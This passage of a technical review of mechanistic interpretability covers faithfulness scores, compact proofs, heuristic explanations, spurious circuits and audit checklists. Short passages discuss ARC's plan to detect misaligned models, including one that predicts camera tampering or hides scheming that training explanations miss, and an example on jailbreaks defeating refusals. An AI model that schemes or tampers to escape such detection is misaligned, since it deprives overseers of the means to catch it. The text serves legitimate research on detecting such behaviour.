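| Found by search methods, all four tasks | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

With zero ablation on the year task, the score ranked pairs of circuits less accurately than chance. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the circuits they were compared with. In the models with known mechanisms, scores computed with resampling misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of pairs.

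The bottom row compares circuits found by four automatic search methods. Under resampling, the rate ranged from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent across the methods, so a researcher who relies on the score may discard a better circuit that the search has found. Measuring logit or probability differences instead of the KL divergence gave similar rates.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits to what they call context distortion. Parts of a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit that happens to work well with the replacements can therefore outscore one that better reproduces the model's behaviour. To test this, they restored some of the original signals to both circuits in each of 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In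 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals. It does not provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not compute by itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so the 96 per cent does not mean a typical restoration would work.

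### The case for keeping the score

The best defence of faithfulness is that most of its ranking errors under resampling are small. It misranked 2,879 of 50,535 pairs of altered circuits in pretrained models, and in half of these the circuit it ranked higher did worse by at most one percentage point, or about three answers in 300 (100 prompts with three replacements each). The difference was five points or more in only 333 pairs, fewer than one in 100 of all pairs compared. Between published circuits and altered versions of them, faithfulness misranked 31 of 630 pairs, all by less than five points.

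Some disagreement between faithfulness and answer matching is also unavoidable, because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has almost the same probabilities but a different top answer, so it scores higher on faithfulness. A circuit that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has very different probabilities but the same top answer, so it scores higher on answer matching. It is not obvious that answer matching ranks the two circuits correctly.

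Answer matching is not a neutral test either, because it also relies on resampling. The high rates for mean and zero ablation therefore partly show that different ablations give different results, as Miller and colleagues had already found. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the real mechanism.

This defence does not apply to zero ablation, where the losses were often large. It is also weaker for circuits found by search, because the candidates are often close in quality. Resampling misranked up to a quarter of those pairs, although the average loss was below two points for every method.

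Researchers can add controls to catch worse failures. Khadka trained a program to find small circuits in GPT-2 small by rewarding it for faithfulness, so a flawed score could do particular harm. Khadka checked the program's circuits for seven behaviours it had not trained on. Removing each circuit from the full model left almost none of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero. For the six behaviours with published circuits, the program recovered 42 of the 44 components earlier researchers had identified.

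But beating a random circuit is easy, and two similar circuits would probably both pass these checks. If one has a faithfulness of 0.91 and the other 0.93, that difference is a poor reason to prefer the second. It would be better to check whether the second still scores higher under another ablation and on new inputs, and then to try a swap for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

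## Explanations checked by proof

A faithfulness score covers only the inputs researchers tested, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. For a small network, the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. Suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, and running the network on each one gives its exact accuracy.

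This takes no understanding, because it works the same way for any network. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number should be able to establish its accuracy with much less calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to grade explanations. A good explanation should lead to a short proof that still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

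### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers on this task, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38. It then copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy. A computer then does the calculation on one network's weights, and the length of the proof is the amount of calculation required. For anything the explanation leaves open, the calculation uses the most harmful values possible, much like an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to those values.

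In the sequence 10, 25, 40, 30, attention to a mixture of 10 and 25 can do no more harm than attention to the worse of the two. If the network answers 40 for sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 30 and 25, 25, 40, 30, it must also answer 40 for the original sequence. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This makes the number of cases grow with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

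Shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also rely on attention rising steadily with the size of the number. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case within it. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
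| Sub-cubic, bounding the parts separately | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ because of a small insight into the network. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's logit for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers, while another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. A researcher who has noticed that both parts depend on the same number can combine their average effects before taking the minimum, and so guarantee 10.

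The guarantee is also stronger when the explanation fits the particular network better. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same type and length and found tighter bounds for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

### How small errors add up

The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the component that tracks the size of the number is about 620 times as large as the next one, so ignoring everything else causes little error. To save more calculation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. This introduced a small error in each matrix, and they had to assume in the proof that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. That made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

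Errors without a pattern tend to cancel. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation.

This gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general way to turn a crosscoder into a proof, so proofs don't have to be written by hand for each task. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most the layer could magnify it, then adds the layer's own error. If each layer adds an error of 1 and can triple the error from the layer before, the bound is 1 after one layer and 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 after four.

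This method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, but none for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the new crosscoder retained 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one.

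### Using a proof to compare explanations

Compact proofs have been more successful on small networks with exact tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that take two reorderings of five objects and output the single reordering equivalent to applying one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and proposed an explanation that combines the two earlier ones.

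One program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in that network, then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must also be right. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it is then weaker.

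Wu and colleagues used the new explanation to prove that 45 per cent of the networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, and this was three times faster than running every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete. A low guarantee for one of the other networks is harder to interpret, since the network may work differently or the proof may be too loose.

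### Checking each step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for directly testing an explanation's intermediate steps, which a guarantee about accuracy tests only indirectly. The researcher writes the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. For each step, the researcher also supplies one translation from activations to the program's symbols and another from symbols back to activations.

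| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Given the network's own state before a step, the program produces the network's state after it |
| Prefix equivalence | Run from the original input, the program reaches the network's state at each step |
| Component replaceability | Replacing one step of the network with the program's version leaves the final output unchanged |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing everything up to a step leaves the final output unchanged |

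The prefix axioms are needed because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on half of them.

The axioms can be checked without proving that they hold exactly. Palumbo and colleagues estimate each axiom's error rate on test inputs and report an upper limit on it with 95 per cent confidence. This is weaker than a proof, since it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, but it is much easier to obtain.

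Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and up to five variables. The network was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. According to their explanation, the first layer collects the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check the formula against the 32 possible combinations of true and false. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as one that can be true.

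The clauses read from the first layer's activations matched the formula in every test case, if the order within a clause is ignored. Replacing the layer with the program's version changed the final answer for at most 4.2 per cent of formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists the combinations that activate each neuron, while the other uses decision trees, which can also represent combinations that suppress it. The simple description got the state of at least one neuron wrong for up to 30.9 per cent of formulas, compared with 18.2 per cent for the trees. But when the researchers replaced the neurons with each description, the simple one changed fewer final answers (0.3 per cent against 1.3 per cent), so anyone who tested only the output would have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons.

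The translations also affect the result. When converting symbols back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues had to make active neurons artificially strong. Without this adjustment, the replacements changed 13.5 per cent of answers for the simple description and 24.9 per cent for the trees.

They also tested the "clock" explanation of addition modulo 113 and found no errors when they counted two intermediate states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they instead compared the results of the multiplication step to one decimal place, the explanation failed to match the network on essentially every input. The explanation correctly describes how that step affects the rest of the computation, but not the exact numbers the step produces.

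### Circuits that hold over a range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proof to check circuits in image classifiers. A circuit that matches the full network on a set of test images may stop matching after a tiny change to the pixels. The paper therefore requires input robustness, which means that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every image in a small range around each test image. Patching robustness requires the outputs to stay within a set distance of each other for all values that the activations outside the circuit could take over a range of inputs.

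To check either property, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verification program then calculates how much the two outputs can differ. It can do this for a whole range of values at once because it tracks upper and lower bounds through the layers instead of single values.

On four standard image datasets, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of circuits chosen by ordinary tests were robust to changes in the input. The certified circuits were all robust, because the search kept only changes to the circuit that it could certify. They were only slightly larger, with an average of 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for handwritten digits. But finding a circuit took much longer, about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second for small colour photographs. The guarantee applies only near the chosen images.

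### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy circuit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The final output is 1 if an odd number of nodes output 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the whole circuit outputs x₂. A smaller circuit is faithful here if it also always outputs x₂.

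| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two useless parts, v₂ and v₃, which cancel each other. Testing one part at a time makes both look essential. The subset-minimal circuit has no useless parts, but it computes x₂ in a roundabout way even though v₁ supplies it directly.

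A common search method starts with the whole network and removes parts one at a time for as long as the circuit stays faithful. It can get stuck at v₁, v₂ and v₃, because removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit. The search can get stuck this way only if adding a part can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as adding v₂ to v₁ does. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when a circuit has both kinds of robustness, provided that the range for patches includes the range for inputs and that activations from different inputs in the range can be freely combined. The search then always finds a subset-minimal circuit, but finding the smallest circuit of all is still much slower.

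### Explanations weaker than proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour in AI, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, and that proving a pattern does not exist is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect a different proportion.

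ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate, on the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The estimate may change when someone finds another connection. For π, the estimate is one-tenth. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, because ARC approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

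An explanation that comes without a guarantee has to be graded another way. ARC adds two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. The first is how many arbitrary facts the explanation uses, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know those facts. In ARC's example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

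Suppose we notice that the final gate is an OR gate. This takes 1 bit to state, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and "X or not X" is always true. Describing the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

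### Two mechanisms behind one behaviour

ARC wants such explanations because a model can produce the same output for very different reasons. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that predicts a smiling face will appear on camera. The model may predict this because a person is standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera to make it show a picture of a face. A proof that the prediction is accurate would not distinguish the two cases, since the image is the same.

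The plan is to find an explanation for the model's predictions in ordinary cases, and then check whether it also accounts for a new prediction. If it doesn't, the model may have produced the same output in a different way, and someone should investigate. The explanation has to be specific, because a general one like "faces often appear on this camera" would cover both the ordinary cases and the new one even if the model handled them differently.

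ARC regards finding these explanations as the riskiest part of the plan. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests learning them by gradient descent while the network is being trained. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the serious difficulty that a model's secret scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a search for explanations of that performance could miss it. The search would have to explain the scheming without also explaining countless other details that are irrelevant to performance.

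ARC has since adopted a more measurable goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). An estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. The advantage could be largest for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but about three million runs could estimate the three probabilities separately.

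*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a first success. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the method relies on this randomness, and that it will probably need extra information about which patterns to track in trained networks, which contain the structure people want explained.

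### What a proof is worth

A compact proof guarantees that a model reaches a minimum accuracy on a stated set of inputs, whether or not the explanation behind the proof is right. If the proof is short and the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy, the model's weights very probably have the structure the explanation describes. However, the results for whole networks so far come from toy transformers and other small networks.

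Proof also requires an exact definition of the behaviour. For the choice between two tasks, a theorem could state that Gemma picks the task with the higher fitted utility in at least 90 per cent of the 18 million pairs. Checking every pair in both orders would take 36 million runs of a 27-billion-parameter model, and current methods offer no useful shortcut. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would estimate the rate to within about one percentage point, and certainty about an average like this is rarely worth the extra computation. Proof is more useful when a single rare failure matters, or for comparing explanations of a small network.

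A proof can be certain without explaining anything, as the 16.8 million runs show. With a compact proof, a person can follow the theorem and leave the arithmetic to a computer, and so can still inspect the reason for the result. But Gross and colleagues had first worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods, and they say their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights.

ARC does not require anyone to understand its explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. Someone who asked why the model wrote the story would not learn the answer from such an explanation. It could still serve as an alarm by showing that the model chose this story through a different mechanism than usual, but someone would then have to find out what that mechanism was.

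## Ruling out rival and spurious explanations

A circuit can pass its tests and still be the wrong explanation of a behaviour. A different circuit may pass the same tests, in which case a researcher needs an experiment whose result depends on which circuit is right. The tests may also be so easy that the method would find an explanation even in a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, the researcher applies the same method to such a network and compares the scores.

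### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to try a very large share of the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Simpler logic gates can compute this in more than one way. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "A and not B" and for "B and not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

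Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One of them, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates whose output matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

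The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to search for its variables in the activations. Méloux and colleagues tested only the two algorithms above. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. Training one network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers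 alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if one contains a neuron that the other lacks, even if the circuit works without it. The circuit search also tested only whether a circuit gives the right answers by itself, not whether the behaviour disappears without it. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different steps and both passed the stricter test.

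### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how rival explanations arise in a smaller case. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B. It outputs 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals X. Three circuits reproduce this behaviour: A alone, B alone, and A with B. A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit will reject the pair, although the pair is the correct description. Simplicity is also no reason to choose A over B, since the two neurons do the same thing.

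Interchange interventions rule out both circuits. The researcher runs the network with X = 0 but sets A to 1, the value it has when X = 1. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A. The completeness test would also rule them out, because the network still gives the right answer when only one of the neurons is removed.

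Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would be enough to produce it. Testing more interventions can only reduce the number of circuits that match the network exactly. But in a large network, a second pathway may work only on some inputs, and the researcher does not know in advance which intervention will reveal it. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

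### Mappings that do the network's work

An interchange intervention depends on a mapping, which specifies the activations that hold each variable of the algorithm. In early work, researchers mapped each variable to a group of neurons. They now usually allow linear mappings, so a variable can also correspond to a direction in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated mappings.

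Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof requires five conditions:

- the possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as texts do
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
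- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Suppose the network that adds a, b and c really calculates b + c first, but a researcher believes that it starts with a + b. If the activations still identify all three inputs, a flexible mapping can read them off, calculate a + b and output the result as if it were a variable of the network. When the researcher changes this variable's value, the mapping can calculate the new final sum and choose activations that produce it. The test then succeeds even though the mapping, rather than the network, calculated a + b.

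Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained mappings for Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. Their proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm's predictions matched the results of the interventions perfectly, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

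The random models did not meet the last of the five conditions, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. In a simpler task, even the flexible mapping matched one algorithm only about half the time, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mapping's limited size.

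Allowing only linear mappings avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is evidence that some are not stored this way. Nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the mapping should be. A researcher can at least report the type of mapping used and test the same type on a copy of the network with random weights. If the random network matches the algorithm equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

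### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a case in which different circuits were not really rivals. They studied copying, where a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should continue with D. They made a set of sequences for each of four bands of tokens, from rare to common in the training text, and added a control set. They ran an automatic circuit search three times on each set for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

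The circuits for rare tokens contained more connections than those for common ones, and many connections appeared in only one frequency band. Much of this variation came from the search, since repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Connections found in one band also helped with tokens from the others, and swapping activations between bands worked. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. These results count against the idea, suggested by the diagrams, that the model copies rare and common tokens differently.

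This null result could mean that the tests cannot detect real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points and differences within a component.

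Only tests of individual connections showed that the differences between the circuits did not reflect different computations. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 20 later components, and the search selects one of these connections. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all 20 because they start from a selected head. Source-level scores were up to 85 percentage points higher, so they can make a circuit look faithful when its selected connections do little by themselves.

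Whether uniqueness matters therefore depends on the claim. Many circuits can support the explanation that the model looks for an earlier occurrence and copies what came next, but none of them alone supports the claim that a particular connection exists for rare words. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting a circuit needs to know every pathway that can produce it. Someone who wants to predict mistakes can tolerate several explanations if they all predict the same mistakes.

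For example, a model might choose between two tasks by scoring each one or by looking up the winner in a memorised list. Both methods would lead to the same choices on familiar tasks but could lead to different ones on new tasks, so a developer who plans to use the model on new tasks has to find out which method it uses.

### Explanations where there is nothing to explain

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose signal apparently responded to the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If there is no real effect and a researcher runs 1,000 tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 will produce one.

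*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that after the weights of BERT, an older language model, were replaced with random numbers, several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove weak correlations like these, but it does not help when a random network gives strong results.

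Several common methods can produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. Attribution methods highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some of the resulting images still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. Probes can read properties of a sentence from random networks with high accuracy. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found features that seemed interpretable and whose automatic labels scored highly.

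A spurious explanation can also arise from a real pattern in the activations. A random network still receives real text and transforms it without destroying all the information. Its activations for "wonderful" will differ from those for "dreadful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's result correctly describes what the activations contain, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise opinions.

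### Setting a baseline

Guessing at random is therefore too weak a comparison for a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on many networks with the same design but random weights, and counting how often they score at least as well as the trained one. If there are B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

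If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Comparing trained models with random networks changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. When probes read sentiment from BERT, every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it comes with the words themselves.

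The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's representations of their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers, whereas the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers improve the prediction, but by much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

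Each baseline tests a different alternative:

| Baseline | How to set it up | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Randomise the whole network and repeat the analysis | The result does not depend on anything the network learned |
| Random layers | Keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers after them | The information came from the words, not from later computation |
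| Random circuits | Draw circuits with the same number of connections and score them with the same ablation | Any circuit of that size would do |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels to the inputs at random and train the probe again | The probe can fit meaningless labels, or the test examples leaked into its training |

Random circuits are usually the easiest baseline to beat. A search tries many circuits and keeps one of the best, so its result should beat a randomly drawn circuit even if it scores well mostly by chance. A fairer comparison also runs the search on the randomised network and scores the best circuit it finds there. Neither comparison shows which circuit is right. In the example with neurons A and B, both single-neuron circuits would easily beat an empty one.

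### What each kind of evidence supports

A result can be far above its baseline and still not support the claim a researcher bases on it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of observation, intervention and counterfactuals, in which evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next. Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests but answers others because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

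| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations differ between refused and answered prompts | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to cause refusals |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusals on the prompts tested | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the change works against new jailbreaks |
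| Counterfactual: a given change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. The model might now refuse 20 prompts it used to answer, or it might refuse 35 it used to answer and answer 15 it used to refuse. The average effect is the same in both cases, but anyone who wants to know whether the intervention would have stopped a particular attack needs the result for that attack.

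Some counterfactuals about a network are easy to test, because a researcher can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To test that, the researcher has to know which activations represent this recognition and what else should stay the same.

Evidence at the right level may also fit more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will never show which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, the translation neuron might respond either to doctors or to men, and only testing it on a new kind of sentence can show which.

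In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, for instance because a paper called a circuit "the" circuit for a task. That figure depends on how literally readers take words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. It shows that the wording is often ambiguous, not that half of the findings are wrong.

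### Stating the assumptions

Drawing a causal conclusion from an experiment requires assumptions. When patching changes a model's answer, researchers usually conclude that the patched activations normally carry the relevant information. This assumes that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, one that can affect the answer but normally plays no part in it. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can activate such a pathway, so that the answer changes as predicted but for a reason that does not apply to the unpatched model.

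Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section listing its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The other two, which kept such scores separate from causal claims, were both about the failures of existing methods.

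The audit is small, Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and only one person did the coding. Some of the coding seems harsh. The indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues counts as having no test that could have refuted its claims, although they tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of that test. A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders used only each paper's abstract and basic details, which cannot show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The two coders often disagreed about what counted as a partial statement of assumptions.

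The recommendation does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to include a section that says whether a claim is causal, names the method that supports it, lists the assumptions, tests at least one, and explains what would change if an assumption were false. They acknowledge that these sections could become boilerplate. A useful entry would be specific: "We assume that no other heads supply the name. If removing these heads left the answer unchanged, the assumption would be false."

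One objection is that the most important choice, how to define the variables, comes before any causal method is applied, and no formula can make it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán makes this point about whether obesity causes death. Losing weight through exercise, surgery or illness has different effects, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies the change. The claim "This head makes the model truthful" has the same problem, because truthfulness could mean avoiding false statements, admitting uncertainty or not misleading the user. Mathematical methods for discovering variables still require someone to choose, for example, the data and the kind of pattern to look for.

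Results can depend on how a researcher defines a variable without being arbitrary, because once the variable is defined, a claim about it can be false. The definition should be public and precise enough for others to apply. If the claim is that a model prefers creative tasks, the researcher should say whether a funny product description counts as creative, publish the labels, and have other people check a sample of them. A reader who disagrees with the labels can then change them and see whether the preference remains.

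### A checklist for auditing an explanation

A written account of an experiment may also differ from what the researchers did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and more than 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the model, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original run had used only some of the examples, which a reader of the report could not have known.

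The system found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified and 51 that they had missed. When it could read the code but not run it, or saw only the report, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is not a rate for published research, since most of the projects were by AI agents and many of the problems were missing software packages or similar faults. A project also failed a check if any of three automated runs failed it. The three experts were authors of the study, and only one of them assessed each project.

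*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes guidelines that the research community would keep revising, and warns against treating a completed checklist as proof that a finding is correct. An explanation could pass every check below and still be false, but failing one gives a specific reason to doubt it. Most of the checks apply to utility functions as well as circuits.

1. Does the explanation define its behaviour, inputs and variables well enough for someone else to label a new example?
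2. Is the claim about a correlation, the average effect of an intervention, or a single case, and is the evidence of the same kind?
3. Which assumptions does the conclusion need, and what result would show that each one is false?
4. How well does the same method do with random weights, shuffled labels or random circuits of equal size?
5. Which parts of the explanation stay the same when the researchers repeat the analysis with new samples, settings and replacement prompts?
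6. Did the test of a circuit keep only the connections that the explanation names?
7. What is the best rival explanation, and in which experiment would it predict a different result?
8. Did the researchers choose their examples at random, and did they report the ones that did not fit?
9. Does someone else get the same numbers by running the code?

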